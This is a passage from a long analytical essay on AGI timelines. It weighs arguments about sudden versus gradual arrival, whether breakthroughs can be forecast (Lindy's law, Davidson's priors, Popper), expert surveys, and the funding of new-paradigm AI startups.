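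Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looks more closely at the ten largest cases, of which nuclear weapons are the most dramatic. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT rose from roughly 0.5 to 2, then jumped to about 4,500 in 1945. Physicists had found a source of energy that no improvement in chemistry could have supplied, and Deutsch expects something similar of a theory of creativity.

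The record speed for crossing the Atlantic rose roughly fourfold in 1919, when an aeroplane first flew across non-stop. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not cross the ocean this way until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. AGI could arrive in a similar jump if it is defined by the jobs a system can do. A system that handles nine-tenths of a job still needs a person for the rest, so a small improvement in reliability might suddenly let it do many jobs alone. People would then experience a jump even though nobody had made a breakthrough.

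### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

Steven Byrnes expects a large jump, more like the nuclear case. In 2025 he argued that language models will never be able to do what he means by AGI, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He thinks someone will eventually find a different, brain-like learning algorithm that can. AI would then go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in a very short time, perhaps through the work of a small group that few people were watching.

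He also thinks the new method would need very little computation. He guesses it would take a thousandth of what developers used to train language models in 2022, which might mean a single gaming graphics card.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about a hundred million similar units, and he thinks it begins as a nearly uniform learning algorithm. The genome that specifies it is small, and Byrnes, like Deutsch, stresses how little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same cortex enabled people to invent science and rockets, which nobody needed on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists and that AI researchers have not found it.

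This is a good argument that better learning methods are possible, including ones capable of the lasting learning he thinks language models can't imitate. It gives much weaker support to the idea that those methods would take little computation to run, because even a short program can require an enormous amount. A small genome therefore implies very little about how much computation a brain does.

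One reader who replied to Byrnes estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, about as many as it took to train GPT-3. The reader thought that much computation would cost around $200,000, which a small company could afford. But a gaming card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 95 years to do it. Byrnes's guess can be right only if some algorithm needs far less computation than the reader estimated for the brain. Such estimates are very uncertain, and Byrnes's own rests on his views about what neurons compute, which most people can't check.

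### The argument that someone would have found it

In 2008, long before large language models, the early AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether advanced AI would arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky thought a small team might find a few deep insights and build an AI that improved itself until it overtook everyone else. Hanson thought intelligence depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge. He expected different firms to develop these and copy one another, so the whole economy would speed up without any single project leaving the rest behind.

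Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, took a position nearer to Hanson's and debated Yudkowsky in 2021. He expects that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will have built a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. In 2018 he had proposed counting the transition as gradual, rather than sudden, if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

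This reasoning leads to an objection to Byrnes. If a method far better than today's existed, someone would already have found it, because it would be worth trillions of dollars and thousands of clever people are looking for one.

Byrnes admits that valuable technologies rarely appear out of nowhere when people could have had them much earlier. But he says it does happen, and his examples are wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 (with more of its wood where the batter usually hits the ball) and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. An idea can be simple in hindsight and still take people a very long time to find. He also points out that mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and a half, despite a million-dollar prize.

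Most of these examples are not much like AGI. Suitcase design did not attract billions of dollars a year, and a new baseball bat is a small improvement. The nuclear case is closer and fits his claim about suddenness, but not his claim about cost, since the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, according to Grace. The Riemann hypothesis is his best example because it shows that fame, money and talent can fail to produce an answer quickly. It also supports the sceptics who doubt that a breakthrough will come soon.

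A better form of the objection, which does not depend on anyone having already found the complete method, is that incomplete versions will come first and companies will combine them with language models, so the improvement will be spread over several years. The transformer developed this way. In 2014 researchers improved recurrent translation networks by adding attention, and in 2017 others showed that a network could do without the recurrent part.

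Byrnes could answer that partial versions of the brain's algorithm may look useless until the last piece is in place. Gundlach and colleagues describe something similar: ideas that seem modest, or even harmful, in small tests and help only at scale. A laboratory might already have tried such an idea and dropped it after a disappointing result. This would explain how a large industry could miss a good method, but it does little for Byrnes's case. His algorithm is supposed to work on one graphics card, so its advantage should show up in small experiments that academics can afford.

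Events since 2008 have mostly gone the way Hanson and Christiano expected. Large companies built the leading systems with enormous budgets, sold a long series of imperfect versions and quickly caught up with one another. Yudkowsky can fairly say that one general learning method now does much of what Hanson expected to require many separate skills. Byrnes replies that all of this is the history of language models, and that he is predicting something else. His position is consistent, but almost his only evidence is the brain, which is itself the product of a very long and gradual process.

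### From invention to use

Even a decisive idea takes time to have an effect. Five years passed between the transformer paper and ChatGPT. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the next delay would be shorter, because developers spent most of those five years on scaling up that is now done. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to commit to it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

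Older cases support him. LeCun had a working convolutional network in the late 1980s, but such networks took over image recognition only after 2012, when fast graphics processors and more than a million labelled photographs were available to train AlexNet. Someone with a new idea today would not have to wait twenty years for the hardware.

But scaling up was only part of the work between 2017 and 2022. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 by 2020, but turning that kind of model into a popular product took more than two further years and a method of training on human feedback. Developers were also using the wrong balance between model size and training text until the Chinchilla result in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues expect that finding the best way to scale another architecture might take a similar effort.

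Reasoning models are a more recent test of how quickly a new idea can be put to use when large data centres already exist. Researchers published the idea of chain of thought in early 2022, but OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until September 2024. More computation became available in the meantime, but much of the delay came from working out how to train models to reason well. Two or three years may therefore be a better guess than a few months, even for an idea that fits existing systems.

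An idea that does not suit existing chips and data centres could take longer to develop. Current AI chips are designed to multiply large tables of numbers quickly, and a method that relied on other operations might run slowly on them. If Sutton's proposed agents learned from robots or laboratory experiments, larger data centres would not let them gain experience much faster. Alexander also expects leading laboratories to avoid risky new paradigms as long as scaling language models still produces gains, so a good idea might not be properly tested for some time.

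The delay would be shortest if Byrnes is right that a brain-like method would need little computation. A working program could then spread to any data centre within days, and a data centre with 100,000 suitable chips might run 100,000 human-level learners at once. His forecast of a sudden arrival therefore depends heavily on this guess. If the method needed as much computation as today's largest training runs, its inventors would have to persuade a rich company to pay for it, and would probably have to demonstrate weaker versions first.

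## Whether the arrival of a breakthrough can be forecast

Past cases give a rough idea of how long a new method takes to reach products after it is discovered. Forecasting the discovery itself is harder, and some philosophers think it can't be done. Yet most opinions about AGI include such a forecast. Anyone who says that AGI is decades away because it needs a breakthrough is predicting that the breakthrough will come late, and Byrnes's warning about a sudden arrival would matter much less if the breakthrough were 300 years off.

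### The argument that nobody can predict a discovery

Karl Popper gave the best-known version of this argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book attacking theories that predict where history is heading. He wrote that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. The argument depends mainly on the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, which Popper thought was convincing in itself. *Can we predict the future course of history?* (2021), a blog post about the preface, quotes his reason: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known exactly what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957.

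Popper accepted that this was not a logical proof. He said he had found a proof, published in *The Open Universe* (1982), that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine trying to work out what it will conclude next year has to do next year's calculations, and it can't finish them early. A faster machine might predict a slower one, but nobody has a machine that could simulate the world's AI researchers.

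In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that people cannot predict the invention of a radically new concept, since they would need the concept to state the prediction. In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. By describing the wheel, the forecaster has invented it, so nobody else needs to.

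This is a good argument about the content of a discovery, but it has little bearing on the date. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that someone would probably find an easier way to move heavy loads within a thousand years. That prediction describes what the invention would do but not how it would work. People can describe AGI in the same way, for instance as a system that does most paid work, without knowing how to build one.

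Forecasters can estimate the probability of a discovery without knowing how to make it. AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture in mathematics had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year, so someone with a list of 170 such conjectures could have expected about one to be settled each year.

Popper might not have accepted this use of his argument. He allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, but not of developments that depend on new knowledge, and an AGI that needs a breakthrough is such a development. Deutsch follows him in *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he calls any claim to know what is not yet knowable "prophecy". They have a point about confidence, because the figure for conjectures comes from many similar cases, whereas a theory of creativity would be the only one of its kind. That justifies a very wide range of dates, but it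 doesn't rule out giving odds, and a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI has to act on some odds, even if unstated.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind come close to Popper's view. They judge it "near impossible" to predict what changes "true" paradigm shifts would bring, or what effects those changes would have. They were writing about shifts that might take AI beyond AGI, but their reason, that such shifts are inherently hard to predict, applies equally to shifts before AGI. They also say that this difficulty is no reason to dismiss the possibility of such shifts, and they recommend theoretical work on the limits of intelligence that would hold under any paradigm.

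### An estimate from Lindy's law

In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives dates for the next breakthrough. He takes Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has, and applies it to the time since the last great advance in AI.

The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one landmark and the next. Let u be the fraction of the gap that has already passed, so that u is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the last landmark is a years old, the whole gap lasts a/u years. The remaining wait is longer than t if a/u is greater than a + t, which happens when u is less than a/(a + t). So

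P(wait > t) = a/(a + t).

If the last advance came a years ago, the median wait for the next one of equal importance is a years, and there is a 25 per cent chance that it comes within a/3 years. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within three. For modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance of an equal advance within a little over five. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs an advance as large as deep learning should allow a 25 per cent chance that it comes within three to five years. Many people who expect language models to become AGI think it will take about that long.

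With the transformer as the landmark, the same formula also gives a 10 per cent chance of waiting more than 81 years. The average wait is infinite, because the probability falls so slowly as the delay gets longer.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of landmark. Alexander's list includes several others, and the last row here adds the field's founding at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College.

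| Last landmark | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |
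| AI as a field (1956) | 70 years | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |

The choice of row depends on how big a change AGI needs, and people disagree about that. LeCun's view suggests using the transformer row, while Deutsch's suggests a row from 1956 or earlier.

Breakthroughs are also hard to recognise when they appear. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten recalls leaving a doctoral programme in AI in 2016 because deep learning looked like a fad. The transformer was introduced as a better way to translate text. The next breakthrough may already be in a paper that few people have noticed.

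Lindy's law also uses only the current gap between breakthroughs. If neural networks date from 1957, the next three landmarks of the larger kind on Alexander's list came after gaps of 10, 43 and 7 years. Three landmarks in the 69 years since 1957 is an average of one every 23 years. At that rate, the median wait for the next is 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within about six and a half. These figures are close to Alexander's for deep learning and roughly twice his for the transformer, but an average of three gaps is not much better evidence than a single gap.

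Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter than his figures suggest. Discoveries may get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but he says fields usually attract enough new people to keep the time between discoveries about the same. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented rate, and AI systems may soon add to their number. But the extra researchers will help only if they work on alternatives to scaling, and leading laboratories have little reason to pursue those while scaling still brings gains.

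He answers that if scaling stops working, the laboratories will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have "lying around", and progress will then resume. This could happen, but only if one of those proposals is the right one, and Lindy's law gives no reason to believe that.

### If more than one idea is missing

Alexander's calculation is for a single advance. Suppose instead that important ideas arrive at random, at a constant average rate of one every nine years. The chance that none arrives in the next nine years is e^(−1), or 37 per cent, and the chance of exactly one is also 37 per cent. There is therefore a 63 per cent chance of at least one, but only a 26 per cent chance of at least two and an 8 per cent chance of at least three. The median wait is about 6 years for one idea, 15 for two and 24 for three. (Lindy's law gives 50 per cent for at least one, because it leaves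 the true rate uncertain.)

An important idea might also fail to supply what AGI lacks. Another discovery could save as much computation as the transformer did and still do nothing about continual learning. If only one in three such ideas supplies what is missing, a useful one arrives every 27 years on average. The chance of getting one within nine years then falls from 63 to 28 per cent, and the median wait is 19 years.

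Alexander's headline figures are probably too optimistic for anyone who accepts the case for a new paradigm, since many of its proponents think several things are missing. But his main point is still right, that a 28 per cent chance within nine years is far too high for anyone to say that AGI must be remote because it needs a new idea.

### Davidson's estimate from the history of research

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) gets much lower odds from similar mathematics. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and asks what odds of AGI they should give. This person's only information is a yearly report on how many researchers and how much computation were devoted to AI, and on whether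 anyone had built an AGI.

He begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020, 64 years of research had not produced AGI, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a chance of about 20 per cent by the end of 2036.

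Davidson rejects this answer because the rule, applied in 1956, would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50 per cent chance of building an AGI in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Merely counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 per cent.

He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that is 1/N, then in the version Davidson prefers, the chance for the next year after n failures is

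1/(N + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. If N is 300, the chance starts at 1 in 300 and falls only to 1 in 364 after 64 years without success. Someone who expected AGI to be very hard should not be surprised that nobody built it in that time. On this model, the failure so far is weak evidence that AGI is still far off, and a forecast that puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 per cent has to come mainly from an initial belief that the task would take hundreds or thousands of years.

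Davidson used four groups of comparable cases to choose N.

| Comparable cases | Evidence | Suggested chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | at least 1 in 3,000; 1 in 300 on a cautious estimate and 1 in 50 on an optimistic one |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | about ten that could transform society, few of them likely within a decade | below 1 in 100 |
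| Inventions that transformed work and society | two so far, by assumption | below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 solved each year | about 1 in 170 |

He considers the first group the most relevant, but it includes only successes and leaves out fields that tried for a century and failed. He keeps his estimate cautious to allow for this. The data on the conjectures are the best, but he thinks conjectures have the least in common with AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central guess.

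That guess gives a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Counting trials by growth in research effort raises it to 8 per cent, and by growth in computation to 15 per cent, because Davidson expected both to increase quickly. He combined the three methods, allowed for a 10 per cent initial chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Other assumptions he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 per cent by 2036. In Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the central forecast reaches 10 per cent in about 2044 and does not reach 50 per cent until after 2100.

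The version that counts years has the same form as Lindy's law. After n years of failure, the chance of waiting more than t further years is A/(A + t), where A is N + n − 1. If N is 300 and there have been 70 years of failure, A is 369, and the chance of success in the next nine years is about 2 per cent. Alexander's calculation uses 9 in place of 369 and gives 50 per cent. Part of the difference arises because Davidson is predicting AGI itself, while Alexander is predicting the next advance as big as the transformer. The rest comes from Davidson's belief that the task was always likely to take centuries.

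Davidson acknowledges that his method leaves out any evidence of how close researchers are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were very far from it. Now it probably makes them too low, because the person in isolation would not have heard that language models can prove new theorems and learn unfamiliar games. Anyone who thinks the current paradigm might reach AGI should put the odds well above 8 per cent.

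Deutsch is sure that it can't. If he is right, those successes are little help in predicting when anyone will find the missing idea, and forecasters are left with the general record of how long hard discoveries take, which Davidson used. Deutsch would reject such a forecast, but it is hard to see what better evidence a forecaster could have.

### Forecasts that failed in both directions

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Russell gives an example of how quickly a forecast can fail. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning. On a walk afterwards, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron releases more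 neutrons from an atom, and these do the same to other atoms. Russell concludes that it is unwise to bet against human ingenuity.

Rutherford had most of the relevant facts, including the existence of the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. Rutherford still didn't see what those facts made possible. This is the kind of failure one would expect if MacIntyre's argument is right.

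But Szilard did not have a source of power either, because he didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He spent years looking without success. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in 1942. That was nine years after Szilard's idea, which had come to him overnight, and it required a second discovery that he could not have planned. A physicist who had followed his work closely would have had some warning of the reactor.

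Wilbur Wright made a similar mistake about his own invention. He later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

Other forecasters expected success too soon. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, but no fusion power station yet sells electricity. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have tested many since, but none has worked well enough for regulators to approve it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

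Readers of Alexander's post argued about which kind of case AGI resembles. One said he would take the forecasts more seriously if their supporters compared them with the many failed predictions of the past. Another replied that AI has a record of clear advances, and doubted that fusion had anything comparable. But fusion did have such a record, as the standard measure of how close a reactor is to producing net energy improved by a factor of thousands between the 1960s and the 1990s. A working power station was still decades away. Steady progress on a measure shows that AGI is near only if we know what value AGI requires.

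We can't estimate the odds from stories like these. Rutherford's remark is famous because it was contradicted so quickly, and physicists who correctly called something impossible are rarely remembered. The stories do show that expertise in the current state of a field doesn't make someone good at predicting when its next big idea will arrive. Davidson's 11 technologies and the list of conjectures are better evidence because someone tried to collect similar cases and count them.

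### An unknown number of steps

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, is reported to have said that AGI would need conceptual breakthroughs and might take five to 500 years. He wanted 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first.

The range of 5 to 500 years can be read as a serious forecast. Suppose the discovery is equally likely to come in each doubling of the wait, so that a wait of 5 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 20 or 200 to 400. The median wait is then 50 years, and each doubling has a 15 per cent chance. This is a sensible way to express not knowing whether a problem is nearly solved or hardly begun.

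Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) why a breakthrough is so hard to forecast. They describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality, where each rung reduces the effort needed to get a machine to do a new task. Early machines were built for one purpose, while programmable computers needed only new software to take on another. Machine learning then replaced much of the programming with examples, and pretrained language models replaced many of the examples with a written instruction.

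At each stage of AI research, AGI has tended to look close. Once people had programmable computers, only the right program seemed to be missing, and the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop hoped to make significant progress with ten people in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that what now looks like one remaining step may also turn out to be several. One step they name is learning from few examples. Language models can already do this for some tasks when the examples are in their input, but there may be no single method that works for all tasks.

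Earlier disappointments are a serious problem for anyone who says that only one idea is missing, including Deutsch when he suggests that a single idea might be enough. But they don't show that many steps remain, because people one step from AGI would have had the same disappointments as people halfway there.

Davidson tested how much this matters by assuming that AGI requires several steps, completed in order. The yearly chance of success then starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades, the results were within a factor of two of those from his simpler model, because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps are already complete, and all but one could be.

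A forecaster can include this uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose that important ideas arrive at the earlier rate of one every nine years, and that the number of missing ideas is equally likely to be one, two or three. The chance of finding them all within nine years is the average of 63, 26 and 8 per cent, or about 33 per cent. The chance would be lower if ten missing ideas were also a serious possibility, and no measurement of present systems could rule out that number.

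### What experts expect

The best-known evidence that experts want a new approach is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to succeed in producing AGI, 76 per cent of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder reports that 475 people took part, of whom 67 per cent worked in universities and 53 per cent were in North America. According to the AI safety researcher Teun van der Weij, 19 per cent worked in companies. The survey accompanied the work of a panel of 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

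Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun, who had just said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". It contrasted his view with those of Sam Altman, who wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were coming into view, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said AGI could come as early as 2026. It noted that such predictions help justify enormous spending on hardware. Academics have less money at stake, but many can't examine the most advanced systems before release, and some work on approaches that compete with language models for attention and funding.

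The 76 per cent is hard to interpret because "scaling up current approaches" could mean only larger models and more computation. Someone who expects AGI to come from an evolution of the current paradigm, such as a language model with better memory and further training, could still answer "unlikely". The result shows wide doubt about pure scaling in early 2025, but not that three-quarters of researchers think AGI needs a paradigm shift.

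The answers also predate the leading models' good results on ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematical results of 2026. Those successes might have changed some minds, though a respondent who attributed them to new training methods could reasonably give the same answer again.

Respondents were also not asked for a date. Survey answers about dates have been unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where the definition of AGI is easier to meet, the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Those two Metaculus medians are about 37 years apart, so at least one of them must be badly wrong.

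Forecasters have a reputation for always placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. Sarma and colleagues mention an analysis that found this pattern, but say it relied on limited data. More recently, the expected dates have moved closer instead of receding, which suggests that forecasters are responding to new evidence, and perhaps also to one another.

Experts disagree widely even about well-defined achievements. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. A year later, Genewein and colleagues listed an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the problems. If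 mathematicians accept it as a solution to the prize problem, the experts who said 30 per cent or less will have been much too cautious, even though their question was far clearer than the question of when AGI will arrive.

A more useful survey would ask each expert how likely it is that AGI needs a paradigm shift, when AGI will come if it does, and when it will come if it doesn't. One expert might put the chance that a shift is needed at 75 per cent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20 per cent if it is needed and 60 per cent if it isn't. Her overall forecast is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 30 per cent, and half of that comes from the case where no shift is needed, which she considers unlikely. Another expert could reach the same 30 per cent by being certain that a shift is needed but more hopeful than she is that it will come soon.

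If scaling stopped producing gains next year, the first of these two people would cut her forecast from 30 to about 20 per cent. The second might not change his, or might raise it because more researchers would start looking for alternatives. The large surveys record only a date or a doubt about scaling, so they can't show how many experts are in each position.

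## Who is looking for a new paradigm, and whether AI could find it

Investors have put billions of dollars into young companies whose founders think the largest laboratories have overlooked an important idea. These companies, sometimes called "neolabs", have published little so far. The large laboratories expect AI to do more and more of their research, so current systems might help find a new paradigm.

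### The companies and their money

LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, which Observer calls the largest seed round (a start-up's first big fundraising) in European history. The company had about a dozen employees at the time, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* says it had no product and no research results in its own name. In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA, a model that combines images and language. It reportedly matches the best models of slightly larger size with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, which reduces the computation it needs but does not give it a new ability.

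AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the project starts with fundamental research and cannot release a product in three months. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, another company working on world models, also raised $1 billion and already has a product for designers and architects. In September, World Labs (2026) announced that it had agreed to join the chipmaker AMD, where Li will become chief scientist. A deal like this can reward investors whether or not world models lead to AGI.

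Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has raised far more money, though it has revealed far less. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company discouraged its 20 or so employees from naming it on LinkedIn and made job candidates leave their phones in a signal-blocking case. Sutskever had told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb". In July 2026 he said the research concerned overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*.

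Nvidia took a large stake in SSI that month. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expects the money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total SSI had raised at $7 billion and suggested a product might be close. If that product is a language model, as the headline suggests, outsiders will need to know how it learns before they can tell whether it belongs to a new paradigm.

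Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence had given no public demonstration in two years, but that Nvidia had "rare access" to its research before investing. This makes Nvidia's decision better informed than most. But Nvidia also gains a customer, and it can profit whichever approach succeeds, because it has also invested in AMI Labs and sells chips to the companies that are scaling up language models.

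Other founders are pursuing reinforcement learning. David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience. He was reportedly trying to raise about $1 billion in early 2026. Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab has a similar aim.

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded Ndea in 2025 to work on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces a few examples. This could allow learning from very little data, but the number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. With 100 possible operations at each step, there are 100^10, or 10^20, programs of ten steps. If a neural network could narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, fewer than ten million programs would remain. Ndea hopes to use deep learning to guide the search this way, so its approach would keep neural networks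 but use them for a different purpose.

AMI Labs, World Labs and Safe Superintelligence have together raised about $9 billion. Anthropic alone arranged $63 billion of debt for a single purchase of Google's AI chips, as the blogger Zvi notes in *AI #192*. These are different kinds of funding, since Anthropic's lenders expect repayment from an existing business, while a neolab's investors may lose everything. Still, the neolabs can test far fewer ideas at full scale than Anthropic can.

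A large investment does not show that the investor expects success. Suppose Safe Superintelligence, which was valued at $32 billion in 2025, would be worth $1 trillion if its idea worked and nothing if it failed. A 3.2 per cent chance of success would then justify the valuation, ignoring the years of waiting and any later sale of shares. Its investors could think Sutskever is probably wrong and still be making a sensible bet.

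### Whether language models have held back the alternatives

In June 2024 Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He said that laboratories had followed OpenAI in keeping their best research secret, and that excitement about language models had drawn people and money away from everything else. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated the remark in October 2026. By then Chollet had become more hopeful about how soon AGI might arrive.

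Chollet's figure of five or ten years looks too high for the time lost by 2024. GPT-3 was then four years old and ChatGPT less than two. Even if every researcher had dropped every alternative the day GPT-3 came out, the field would have lost four years of work. To reach five or ten, Chollet had to assume that the neglect would continue or that rebuilding the lost expertise would take years. Both could be true, since a student who trains on language models needs time to learn another approach.

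He also has to weigh the losses against the investment that language models attracted. Because of them, investors paid for enormous data centres, which a new method may be able to use, and LeCun was able to raise a billion dollars for an unproven alternative. LeCun complains of a "monoculture" in Silicon Valley, but his company is evidence that dissenters can raise money. The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Safe Superintelligence is even more secretive than the laboratories Chollet criticised, so if it finds something useful, other researchers may not learn of it for years. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, however, says it will release open-source code.

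Scott Alexander is much less worried about neglect. He argued on Astral Codex Ten that laboratories will fall back within a few months on proposals they already have. This assumes that good proposals already exist and need only money and computing power, whereas Chollet thinks ideas need years of work by people who believe in them.

Suppose that when scaling stalls, laboratories have 50 untested proposals, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being what they need. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. If each has only a 0.1 per cent chance, because nobody has developed it beyond a sketch, the overall chance falls to about 5 per cent. Chollet's complaint implies that years of neglect have left laboratories with fewer and worse proposals.

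OpenAI's recent history offers a partial test. The company has published figures for how well its models predict unseen text before post-training. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On this reading, OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the small difference may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

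If the flat stretch is real, OpenAI had a replacement ready, as Alexander would expect. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) recalls that an internal project called RLSlow produced the first convincing results for reasoning models in mid-2023, within months of GPT-4's release.

But the case supports Alexander only in part. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, over a year after the first results, which is much longer than his few months. The company was also working on the idea before there was any obvious need for it. And reasoning models evolved from language models, so people who already worked on language models were well placed to develop them. LeCun's design or Sutton's would require skills that a language-model laboratory may no longer have. Prediction also began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so a laboratory that had abandoned language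 models during the flat stretch would have given up too early.

### What Altman conceded

In early 2026 Sam Altman said he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find" that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes him as adding that he would look for a "mega breakthrough". Marcus's transcript also includes the bracketed words "with AI's help", which summarise something Altman said.

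Marcus treats this as an admission that scaling will not lead to AGI, and contrasts it with Altman's statement in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build it. But Altman claimed only that another large advance is there to find, and Marcus's reading requires the stronger claim that AGI is impossible without one. Someone can expect a better architecture to exist and still think the present one would reach AGI more slowly, since even the transformer mainly saved computation.

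Marcus also cites Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI was "not built right", and Meta's delay of a new model. Either could have happened for reasons unrelated to the limits of scaling. He makes a stronger point when he observes that Altman did not claim to have found the new architecture.

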